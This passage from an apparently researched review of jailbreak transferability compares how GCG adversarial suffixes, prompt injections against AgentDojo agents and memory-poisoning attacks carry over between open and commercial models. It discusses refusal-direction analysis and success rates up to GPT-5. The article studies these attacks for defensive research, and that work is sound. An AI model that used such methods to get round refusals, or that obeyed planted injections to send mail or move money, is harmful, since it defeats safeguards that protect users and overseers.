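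The 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues also comes close to the proposed test, comparing suffixes from several source models, including LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. The suffix from these models had the highest average success rate on a group of commercial models, so Vicuna was not the only useful source. But the average does not show whether the gain was on Claude, as the hypothesis predicts, or on the other targets. If the suffix did better on all of them, the models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs were simply better sources.

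Results on open models are also mixed. Suffixes from Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger versions of Vicuna, as expected of closely related models. But the 2023 suffixes also had success rates close to 100% on several open models that were not used in the search. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because some of those models, such as Pythia-12B, already had little resistance.

GPT-3.5's similarity to Vicuna may have raised the transfer rate, but suffixes could transfer without it. The hypothesis is also hard to test on commercial models, because outsiders can't examine their internals to see how closely they resemble Vicuna.

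### Similarity between open models

With open models, researchers can measure the resemblance directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can give two models the same prompts and check, for example, whether two prompts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. This works even when the models' lists have different lengths and can't be compared number by number.

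*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) applied this idea to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It measured the similarity of the models' representations on harmless prompts, so this measure does not depend directly on how the models react to harmful requests. It then tested 33 types of jailbreak and found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer if the two models had similar representations, and also if it worked strongly on the source model.

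Only two of the 33 types were GCG suffixes, both taken from earlier work. Most of the others were readable, such as role-playing scenarios and appeals to authority, and some disguised the request in a cipher or code. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than ciphers. The team suggests that natural-language attacks exploit something models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. Suffixes could fit either description. They look like nonsense, but Zou and colleagues noticed that some contained readable fragments resembling instructions, which seemed to happen more often when they optimized a suffix on several requests and models.

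Models can also be related through their weights, when developers fine-tune the same released model for different purposes. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2 7B Chat, using only the original model's activations. Classifiers using activations from roughly the 15th layer onward were right about 75% of the time or more on descendants they had not seen in training. This accuracy should be judged against how often the jailbreaks transferred, since always guessing the more common outcome can also give a high accuracy.

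### Training on another model's harmless answers

Similar models may also have similar safety training, so a correlation between similarity and transfer does not show that similarity causes transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested for causation by making models more similar and checking whether transfer increased. In each of three pairs of models, the student was fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, and the teacher was given only harmless instructions.

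Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. To prevent this, the team also trained each student on 5,120 refusals of harmful requests that the student itself had generated. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then leveled off. The largest gain, from 0.28 to 0.42, came from distilling a Gemma 2 model into Qwen 2.5 14B, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These gains are large, given that the team had rarely seen a similarity above 0.5 between any two models. Distillation within a family, such as from Llama 3 8B to a 3B model, had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because the models already had much in common.

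The team then measured how well jailbreaks that worked on the student carried over to the teacher. Let $\mu(p, \text{student})$ be the strength of a jailbreak $p$ on the student and $\delta(p, \text{teacher})$ its success on the teacher. For a chosen threshold $\tau$, the transfer rate is

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{|A_\tau|} \sum_{p \in A_\tau} \delta(p, \text{teacher}), \qquad A_\tau = \{\,p : \mu(p, \text{student}) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

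This is how well jailbreaks that meet a strength threshold on the student work on the teacher, on average. For the existing jailbreaks, it rose during distillation for all three pairs and at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

This result is only indirect evidence that similarity increases transfer. Distillation changes neither the teacher nor the existing jailbreaks, so each jailbreak works as well on the teacher as it did before. $T_\tau$ can rise only because a different set of jailbreaks now passes the threshold on the student. Greater similarity could cause this by making the student vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as its teacher. The extra refusal training could also cause it by making the student stricter, so that only the more powerful jailbreaks still pass, and those would probably do better on any target. A control student with the same refusal training but without the teacher's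 answers would help separate the two explanations.

A second experiment, closer to the situation of Vicuna and GPT-3.5, used a variant of GCG to optimize new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. The suffixes from the distilled students transferred better to the teachers at every threshold. Because the suffixes themselves changed, the gain cannot come only from sorting a fixed set of jailbreaks differently. The comparison may still favor distillation somewhat, because it used the best checkpoint from each training run.

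Together, these experiments make it plausible that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers raised the transfer rate to GPT-3.5, but they do not show by how much. The team acknowledges testing only three pairs, with one training setup and one way of making new suffixes. They also seem to have softened their main claim. The 2025 preprint says greater similarity "causally increases transfer", while the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* replaces "causally" with "systematically".

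Attacks that manipulate a model's internal representations, rather than the text it reads, also suggest that shared representations matter for transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), such attacks jailbroke the language models they were built for but did not transfer to others. The paper also proves, for a simple case, that two networks can give the same output for every input while representing the inputs differently, so an attack on one network's representations need not work on the other.

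*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* contrasts such attacks with attacks on the input, which all the models share, and reports that the latter "transfer readily". Suffixes are text, so they should belong to this second group, yet they almost never transferred to Llama 2. A shared input is therefore clearly not enough for transfer, though it may be necessary.

### The refusal direction

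Overall similarity is a crude measure because a model's activations also represent features of a prompt that are irrelevant to refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the part relevant to refusal in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, the published version of the study whose regressions linked transfer to a push away from refusal.

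The analysis starts from the *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. To find it, researchers give a model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

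Subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse harmful prompts less often, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore affects refusal rather than merely correlating with it. It can differ from layer to layer, so Ball and colleagues used the layer where it had the most effect on behavior.

A suffix changes the activation at the end of the request. Let $d$ be the change, meaning the activation with the suffix minus the activation without it. Ball and colleagues split it into two parts:

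$$\text{suffix push} = -\langle d, v\rangle, \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \left\lVert d - \frac{\langle d, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v \right\rVert.$$

The suffix push is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal, and the orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation perpendicular to the refusal direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the refusal direction were $(1, 0)$. If a suffix moved the activation from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, the push would be 2 and the orthogonal shift would be 1. A third measure, *refusal connectivity*, is how strongly the request's activation points in the refusal direction before the suffix is added.

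Ball and colleagues ran GCG on four models, generating 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 questions, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A Llama 3 70B model judged the answers and agreed with a human reviewer on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

Most of this experiment tests universality, meaning whether a suffix works on new requests to the *same* model. Ball and colleagues also call this transfer, but they studied transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. The table gives the coefficients from their combined regressions, which estimate the effect of each measure while controlling for the others. A positive coefficient means a higher value goes with more success. The last column gives the share of the variation in success that the measures explain.

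| Suffixes from → tried on | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Refusal connectivity | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → itself | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna → itself | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 → itself | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 → itself | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen 2.5 | 1.34 | 0.53 | −1.26 | 0.35 |
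| Qwen 2.5 → Llama 3.2 | −0.99 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) | −1.64 (not significant) | 0.04 |

Suffix push was the best predictor of success overall, except on Vicuna, where the request itself mattered more. On Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21. Orthogonal shift had a small and inconsistent effect. When Ball and colleagues analyzed it on its own, larger shifts were associated with more success on all four models, but when they controlled for push, the effect became negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. This suggests that much of the apparent effect of orthogonal shift came from suffixes with a strong push, which also tended to change the activation in other ways.

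The similarity between requests mattered much less, explaining at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one question worked on another. Some suffixes even failed on the question they were made for but worked on others. This makes sense if a successful suffix mainly weakens refusal in general, largely regardless of the request's content.

Suffix push also predicted success when suffixes from Llama 3.2 were used on Qwen, though the effect was smaller, multiplying the odds by about 4. None of the measures had a significant effect when Qwen's suffixes were used on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very low success rate of those suffixes. With almost no successes, a regression cannot estimate what distinguishes them from failures. The fitted model gives a typical combination less than one chance in ten billion of succeeding, which is not a believable estimate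 from 9,900 trials. The result therefore does not show that suffix push is irrelevant on Llama 3.2, where it did predict success for the model's own suffixes.

This limits what the method can explain about failed transfer, because it works best where suffixes succeed fairly often, and the most interesting cases here are those where they almost never do. The Llama 2 result is still helpful because suffix push had its largest coefficient there. The few suffixes that worked on Llama 2 seem to have worked in the same way as on other models. Llama 2 may therefore resist suffixes because few of them push it far enough from refusal, rather than because it refuses through an entirely different mechanism.

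The preference-optimized models were also not consistently more resistant in these results. Ball and colleagues list both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 as preference-optimized, yet suffixes generalized most widely on Qwen and much less on Llama 3.2. Vicuna, the only one of the four models without preference optimization, fell in between.

### Overfitting to the source model

Even a good source model can yield a suffix that transfers badly if the search runs too long. This may be why success on commercial models declined in the second half of Zou and colleagues' four-model search. The early steps may have found weaknesses that the models shared, while later steps may have exploited details of Vicuna and Guanaco that the commercial models lacked. This is similar to overfitting, where a model trained too long on a small data set starts to fit the peculiarities of its examples.

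Zou and colleagues could have made this worse by keeping, after 500 steps, the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models, which was not necessarily the one that transferred best. An earlier suffix from the same search might have achieved higher rates than those reported in 2023. However, the evidence comes from a single run, and Zou and colleagues claim only that fewer steps helped in some cases.

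Overfitting is unlikely to explain the failures on Llama 2. If the suffixes from Meade and colleagues' 500-step searches had overfitted badly, they should have done poorly on MPT-7B-Chat as well, but they worked well there.

### Why similar models can differ in resistance

These accounts can explain some failures. In the study of 20 open models, transfer depended on how strong a jailbreak was on its source model and how similar the source and target models were. This fits the failure of the weak suffixes from Llama 2 13B on the 7B version. Low similarity could also explain why suffixes from Vicuna alone did badly on both versions of Claude, although nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

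Similarity between two models cannot explain why suffixes often transfer better in one direction than the other, because it is the same in both directions. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. In tests by Wertheizer and colleagues, the difference was even clearer between Llama 2 and Mistral, with Llama 2's suffixes working better on Mistral than Mistral's did on Llama 2. In both cases the more resistant model was the better source, perhaps because a search on a less resistant model can stop too early.

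DistilLlama2 shared Llama 2 Chat's pretrained weights and learned from its answers, but it lacked that model's resistance to suffixes. A close relationship between models therefore seems to affect which suffixes transfer to a target that suffixes can break, but it does not determine how hard the target is to break. We can describe that difficulty as how hard a suffix must push against the refusal direction, but this does not tell us which part of a developer's training increases it.

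For commercial models, the effects of model similarity and safety training are difficult to separate. Vicuna was trained to imitate the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, so if GPT-3.5 was vulnerable because of its similarity to Vicuna, suffixes from Vicuna should work less well as OpenAI's later models diverge from that version. Better safety training would also lower the success rate. Because both explanations predict a decline in transfer, researchers cannot distinguish them unless they also test suffixes from a source closer to the newer model.

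## Later commercial model versions, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI's dated model snapshots, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 from 13 June 2023, let researchers check whether jailbreak success rates fell with each new version. In the most complete comparison, the later OpenAI snapshots had higher success rates. The large drops are mostly between different models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or Claude 1 and Claude 2. The near-zero rates on GPT-5 come from a different kind of test.

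### Snapshots from June and November 2023

That comparison comes from HarmBench (February 2024). Mazeika and colleagues optimized suffixes on four open models at once, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and tested them on eight commercial models. They judged the answers with a classifier they had fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. The table gives the results for the 200 ordinary requests as percentages, averaged over the inputs tried rather than pooled.

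| Target | Request alone | With suffix | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 16.5 | 45.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4 0613 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 4.1 |

On GPT-3.5, the success rate with a suffix rose from 45.6% in June to 55.8% in November. The November snapshot also answered twice as many requests without a suffix, so the gain from adding one fell from 29.1 points to 20.8. Much of that fall occurred because the November snapshot refused fewer requests to begin with, which left fewer refusals for a suffix to overcome. As a share of the requests each snapshot refused without a suffix, the gain was 35% in June and 32% in November, so GPT-3.5 remained about as sensitive to suffixes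 as before.

The rate also rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, from 14.0% to 21.0%. Here the gain from adding a suffix rose too, from 4.0 points to 14.0, as the rate without a suffix fell from 10.0% to 7.0%. GPT-4 Turbo was a successor to GPT-4 rather than an update of it, so this is not quite a comparison of two versions of one model.

The results for other kinds of request are less clear. On HarmBench's 100 requests with background material, adding a suffix sometimes made the models answer less often. The rate fell from 62.0% to 54.5% for the November GPT-3.5 and from 52.0% to 47.5% for the June GPT-4. Over all 400 text requests, the rate for GPT-3.5 rose from 38.9% to 42.5% between snapshots, while the rates for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were nearly equal at 22.0% and 22.3%. None of these figures shows that a later OpenAI snapshot was clearly more resistant.

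The rate did fall across Anthropic's models, but in one step, from 11.0% on Claude 1 to 1.2% on Claude 2, and it stayed there for Claude 2.1. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the interfaces for Claude and Gemini included filters they could not switch off, so these rates describe the whole product and not the model alone. As far as they knew, OpenAI's interface had no such filter.

A model's date explains little of the difference in success rates. Two of the snapshots are dated 6 November 2023, yet the same suffixes succeeded on 55.8% of requests to one and 21.0% to the other. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also appeared in March 2023, in the first transfer results.

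The low rates on GPT-4 are also less surprising given the results on the source models. Although the search ran on Llama 2, the suffixes succeeded only 16.8% of the time on the 7B version and 13.0% on the 13B version, compared with 83.7% and 71.8% on the two Vicuna models. GPT-4 Turbo resisted the suffixes slightly less well than Llama 2, even though it was not used in the search. So a suffix may fail on both GPT-4 and Llama 2 because it is too weak for a resistant model, whether or not the search had access to that model.

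A new model version can also make one kind of attack more successful and another less so. Mazeika and colleagues tested jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online. The templates' success rate fell from 25.9% on the June version of GPT-3.5 to 2.7% on the November version, while the rate for suffixes rose. That 2.7% is far below the 35.0% for a plain request, which suggests that the November model had learned to recognize the templates themselves. Whatever OpenAI did to counter the templates gave no visible protection against suffixes.

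### Comparing these rates with March 2023

HarmBench excludes the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Zou and colleagues attacked, because OpenAI had not guaranteed their availability past June 2024. Following either model from the beginning therefore requires combining the results of the two studies.

The closest match from 2023 is the single suffix from the Vicuna and Guanaco models, which gained 45.6 points on GPT-3.5 and 21.1 on GPT-4. With HarmBench's figures added, the gains on GPT-3.5 seem to decline steadily, from 45.6 to 29.1 to 20.8 points, while those on GPT-4 fall from 21.1 to 4.0 and then rise to 14.0.

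Even the first sequence is doubtful. The raw success rates on GPT-3.5 were 47.4%, 45.6% and 55.8%, so the gain from adding a suffix shrank entirely because the success rate without one rose from 1.8% to 16.5% and then 35.0%. The requests and the judge both changed between the first two measurements, and either change could have caused the jump from 1.8% to 16.5%. The source models also changed, with Llama 2 replacing Guanaco.

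### Suffixes from Vicuna on early 2024 models

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR, a forerunner of TAP that also uses one language model to reword requests for another. They compared PAIR with GCG, and their July 2024 revision includes results for a slightly newer GPT-4, a snapshot from January of that year.

In one transfer test, a separate suffix was optimized on Vicuna-13B for each of 100 requests, then tried on other models, with Llama Guard as the judge. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) had assembled the requests for *JailbreakBench*, a shared benchmark, because published success rates were so hard to compare. They wrote 55 themselves and took the others from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition.

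| Target | GCG suffixes from Vicuna | PAIR prompts from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 4% | 27% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0% | 1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 4% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 1% |

These percentages are based only on the prompts that had already worked on Vicuna. GCG had succeeded there on 56 of the 100 requests, so 57% on GPT-3.5 means about 32 of the 100 requests, and 4% on GPT-4 means about two.

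Comparing the suffixes with PAIR's readable prompts helps separate resistance to suffixes from resistance to jailbreaks in general. On GPT-3.5, the two transferred about equally well. On GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, PAIR's prompts still worked about a quarter of the time, while the suffixes almost never did. Chao, Robey and colleagues attribute this to people, and presumably other models, being able to understand PAIR's prompts. Both Claude models and Llama 2 stopped nearly all attacks of either kind, so the two differed little there.

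Differences in method probably account for much of the drop from 21.0% on GPT-4 Turbo in HarmBench to 4% on the January 2024 GPT-4 in the PAIR study, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI fixed most of the problem in the eleven weeks between the two models. Both studies also tested a model called Gemini Pro, and its rate was 15.6% in HarmBench and 4% in the PAIR study. The PAIR study used one source model instead of four, required the suffix to have worked on Vicuna first, and used a different judge, which read answers of up to 150 tokens instead of 512.

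GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 also appears in both studies, with nearly identical rates of 55.8% and 57%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the second rate would be about 32% if the team had counted all the requests.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Two years after the first results, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) still found some transfer in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*. They optimized suffixes on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 200 requests per attack type from SALAD-Bench, a large collection of harmful questions. As judged by GPT-4, the suffixes succeeded on 31 of the 200 requests (15.5%) for GPT-3.5 and 34 (17.0%) for GPT-4.

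The same attack succeeded on only 9.0% of requests on Llama 2, the model it was built for. Downey-Webb and colleagues conclude that the suffixes exploit weaknesses that many models share, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may simply have answered some of these requests anyway. The study did not test the requests without suffixes. In HarmBench, the June 2023 versions of the two models answered 16.5% and 10.0% of ordinary harmful requests without any suffix. If they answer SALAD-Bench requests at similar rates, the suffixes may have added little or nothing to the attack's success.

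The study also does not specify which model snapshots it tested, so an experiment published in October 2025 may have used models from 2023. Its overview of attacks gives a different figure for GCG on GPT-3.5, 0.5% rather than 15.5%, without explaining the difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that suffixes still worked on OpenAI's models in 2025, and no evidence about newer versions.

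*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, from September 2026, reports a much steeper drop. GCG worked almost every time on GPT-3.5, about one time in eight on GPT-4o and hardly ever on Claude Sonnet 4. Two other suffix attacks, DSN and AmpleGCG, followed the same pattern, with success rates of 88.00% and 92.33% on GPT-3.5, 11.00% and 13.00% on GPT-4o, and 1.67% and 3.33% on Claude Sonnet 4.

GPT-4o looks less exceptional next to the open models in the same evaluation. GCG succeeded 23.67% of the time on Llama 2, 26.67% on Llama 3, and 97.00% on Vicuna. Once again, a GPT-4 model has a success rate similar to those of the Llama models, and GPT-3.5 is close to Vicuna. Suffixes worked far less often on Claude Sonnet 4 than on any of these models, but another attack, labeled "Adaptive" in the comparison, succeeded 11.93% of the time at first. When allowed the maximum number of queries, it succeeded 44.00%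 of the time, compared with 2.00% for GCG.

*SALSA* (2026) reports a similar gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for attacks that use a trained model to write suffixes. With 100 suffixes to draw on, an existing generator called AmpleGCG-Plus had a 98% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper's new method had a 99% success rate. On GPT-4o, AmpleGCG-Plus had a 22% success rate, but this depended heavily on which models had supplied the suffixes it learned from, so 22% is a poor estimate of GPT-4o's resistance.

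The 2026 results strongly suggest that suffixes still work on GPT-3.5. Researchers broke it almost every time, with higher success rates than any from 2023. The difference from 2023 is that OpenAI has released other models that resist suffixes better, and researchers have moved on to testing those.

### Injections from Qwen against GPT-5 and its contemporaries

The main evidence on GPT-5 comes from the June 2026 ETH Zurich study by Hofer and colleagues, which tested agents instead of chatbots. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read files or send messages. The study used AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. In each test, the agent encountered a planted instruction while doing a harmless task for its user, such as looking up who was invited to an event.

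The attack closely resembles a jailbreak suffix, but Hofer and colleagues placed nonsense tokens both before and after a plain statement of the attacker's goal. They used GCG to optimize these tokens so that the model's response would open with a sentence such as "I will delete all files in the directory". They optimized some injections for a single task and others, called universal, by fitting one pair of nonsense strings to 18 combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

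A prompt injection attacker needs an agent to follow instructions in a document. The requested action, such as sending an email or transferring money, is something the agent should do when its user asks, so the attacker does not have to overcome a refusal to write harmful text, as a jailbreak does. Developers may train models to resist injections separately, and a model could resist one kind of attack well and the other poorly.

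AgentDojo also measures success differently. It checks the state of the simulated environment after the agent has finished, to see whether an email was sent or money was transferred. This is better in one respect, because a lenient judge can't inflate the success rate by counting empty or irrelevant answers. But it can also make an attack look weaker, because the attack counts as a failure if the agent is fooled by the injection but makes a mistake in the tool call, or if it stops to ask a question. GPT-5 often asked for more details before going ahead, even when the injection told it not to.

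To test transfer, the team tried injections optimized on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 task combinations on which the injections had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time, with four injections per combination and six runs per injection.

| Target | Injection for one task | Universal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
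| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | below 2% | below 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | below 2% | below 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the injections succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time, or about 22% on the version trained to reason at length before answering. They nearly always failed on models outside the family, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a partial exception. Even these low rates were measured under favorable conditions, because the team had excluded cases that failed on the source model, Qwen3-4B. Across all 80 combinations in the study, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23.0% of the time with single-task injections and 24.1% with universal ones, and fewer than 1% of the transferred injections worked on GPT-5.

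Hofer and colleagues conclude that transfer depends more on model family than on size. The Qwen results support the claim about size, since a model almost 60 times larger than the source was still vulnerable. The claim about family is less certain because all three Qwen targets are open models, while the four targets from outside the family are all commercial. The commercial models might have resisted because they are unlike Qwen3-4B, or because their developers trained them harder against injections. Testing an open model from another family, such as Llama or Gemma, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

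Some of the success within the Qwen family may not be due to the nonsense tokens either. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker's instruction without any optimized text worked about 25% of the time in the workplace chat tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, though almost never in the other two domains. If the larger Qwen models follow plain instructions as readily, a good part of their 22% to 36% success rates would not be due to transfer. This problem does not affect the results for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the total success rate was already below 2%.

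The low rate on GPT-5 partly reflects how hard GPT-5 is to attack by any method. TAP, which was used to write readable injections, succeeded only 4.5% to 4.7% of the time when aimed directly at GPT-5, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B. Over four independent attempts, however, universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations, so GPT-5 can be broken in this environment. The transferred suffixes did worse than a direct attack by a few percentage points, far less than the tens of points that a comparison with Qwen suggests.

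GCG may also have been a weak attack in this setting. In the two domains the team checked, a variant that ignored the gradients and proposed random token swaps succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. If the gradients contribute so little on the source model, GCG's strings are unlikely to exploit a deep weakness that other models share. The team used one source model, whereas Zou and colleagues used up to four, and it acknowledges that using more could have raised the transfer rates.

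Readable attacks also transfer poorly. Hofer and colleagues cite a large public competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, in which 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen all failed on every closed model. This makes it less likely that only nonsense strings fail to transfer. The result could reflect either better training against injections or a general difference between Qwen and the commercial models.

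### Other attacks on the newest models

Suffixes found by other methods may still work on recent models when GCG suffixes from one small model fail. Hofer and colleagues report that *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) used reinforcement learning to generate transferable suffixes for prompt injection, with high success rates on several frontier models in the same AgentDojo environment. GCG's success rate of below 2% on GPT-5 therefore evidently reflects the method of finding the suffix as well as the model.

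GPT-5 is also more vulnerable to attacks optimized on a more closely related model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they take effect in a later session. It optimized the attack prompts on GPT-5-mini and used them unchanged on GPT-5. The results depended heavily on how the agent stored its memories.

| Memory system | GPT-5-mini (source) | GPT-5 |
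|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of stored text | 80% | 70% |
| Full history kept in context | 60% | 35% |
| Explicit memory notes | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0, a separate memory tool | 85% | 0% |

These prompts are not GCG suffixes, so the rates can't be used to predict precisely how well a suffix optimized on GPT-5-mini would transfer. They show that an attack can transfer to GPT-5 from another OpenAI model and remain almost as effective, which is consistent with the idea that the relationship between source and target matters. That transfer can also be fragile, as the fall from 85% to 0% with Mem0 shows. *Trojan Hippo Bench* attributes the fall to the exact formatting that this kind of memory requires, which the prompts had been tuned to get right on GPT-5-mini.

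Attackers cannot run GCG on GPT-5-mini, which would be the best source of suffixes for GPT-5. This may partly explain the low transfer rates from Qwen.

The newest models are not always more resistant than their predecessors, at least to attacks other than suffixes. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested attacks on models that accept both images and text. In two sets of results, the overall success rate was 8% to 9% on Claude Opus 4.6 but 33% to 44% on its successor, Opus 4.7, and 26% to 39% on Opus 4.8. Suffix attacks may not follow the same pattern, but these results are a reason to test each version before calling it more robust.

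### The rates side by side

The table lists transfer rates for commercial models, in percent. Parentheses show the rate for the request alone, where it was reported with the result. A dash marks a detail not reported with the rates.

| Study | Source of the suffixes | Requests and judge | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Vicuna and Guanaco, one suffix | 388 from AdvBench; string matching | GPT-3.5 0301: 47.4 (1.8); GPT-4 0314: 29.1 (8.0) | Claude 1: 37.6 (0.0); Claude 2: 1.8 (0.0) | PaLM-2, best of eight tries: 36.1 (0.0) |
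| Mazeika and colleagues, February 2024 | Llama 2 and Vicuna | 200 from HarmBench; fine-tuned classifier | GPT-3.5 0613: 45.6 (16.5); GPT-3.5 1106: 55.8 (35.0); GPT-4 0613: 14.0 (10.0); GPT-4 Turbo 1106: 21.0 (7.0) | Claude 1: 11.0 (1.5); Claude 2: 1.2 (0.0); Claude 2.1: 1.1 (0.0) | Gemini Pro: 15.6 (11.5) |
| Chao, Robey and colleagues, July 2024 revision | Vicuna-13B | The 56 of 100 JailbreakBench requests that worked on Vicuna; Llama Guard | GPT-3.5 1106: 57; GPT-4 0125: 4 | Claude Instant 1.2: 0; Claude 2.1: 0 | Gemini Pro: 4 |
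| Downey-Webb and colleagues, October 2025 | Llama 2 7B | 200 from SALAD-Bench; GPT-4 | GPT-3.5: 15.5; GPT-4: 17.0 | – | – |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, September 2026, GCG only | – | – | GPT-3.5: 98.3; GPT-4o: 12.7 | Claude Sonnet 4: 1.3 | – |
| *SALSA*, 2026, AmpleGCG-Plus only | Trained generator, 100 suffixes | – | GPT-3.5: 98; GPT-4o: 22 | – | – |
| Hofer and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen3-4B, universal injection | 20 agent task combinations; state of the environment | GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini: below 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: below 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 7.7 |

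Rates in the same row are comparable, with two exceptions. The PaLM-2 rate is based on eight tries, while the rates for the other 2023 targets are based on one, and the GPT-4o figure for AmpleGCG-Plus depends on which models its training suffixes came from. Only HarmBench's row has two dated snapshots of the same model, so it is the only direct test of whether GPT-3.5 became harder to attack over time.

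Rates in different rows are not comparable, even when the target appears to be the same. For GPT-3.5 alone, they range from 15.5% to 98.3%, and the highest are among the most recent. Comparing the models that appear in both the HarmBench and PAIR rows shows how much a change of method can affect the rate, but it does not show a trend over time. The agent study has no counterpart in the other rows, so its figures cannot be used to extend a trend from GPT-3.5 in 2023.

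## How the judge of harm changes the measured rate

The studies compared so far used different judges, and a stricter judge gives a lower rate even if the suffixes work as well as before. Part of the apparent decline since 2023 could therefore come from a change in measurement. The size of that part depends on what each judge counts as a success and on whether a target's rate was high enough for a stricter judge to lower it.

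Mazeika and colleagues define the success rate for a requested behavior $y$ over $N$ inputs as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big).$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the target model's response to the input $x_i$, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Researchers choose both $c$ and $T$, and either choice can change the rate even if the model and suffix stay the same. Some judges also ignore $y$, so they cannot detect whether the response is related to the request.

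The same responses can produce very different success rates under different judges. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to requests with a suffix attached. Forty contain no refusal phrase, 15 of those 40 attempt the task, and 5 of those 15 would help someone carry it out. The suffix's success rate is then 40% with a string-matching judge, 15% with a judge that counts attempts, and 5% with one that counts only useful help. Someone who found the 40% in one paper and the 5% in another might wrongly conclude that developers had fixed most of the problem.

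### Agreement with human labels

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared nine automated judges with human ratings of the same responses. They applied 17 jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and collected responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. They added Dolphin because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three. Five hired labelers rated each of the 1,361 responses from 1 to 5. The team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and used the median as the correct answer.

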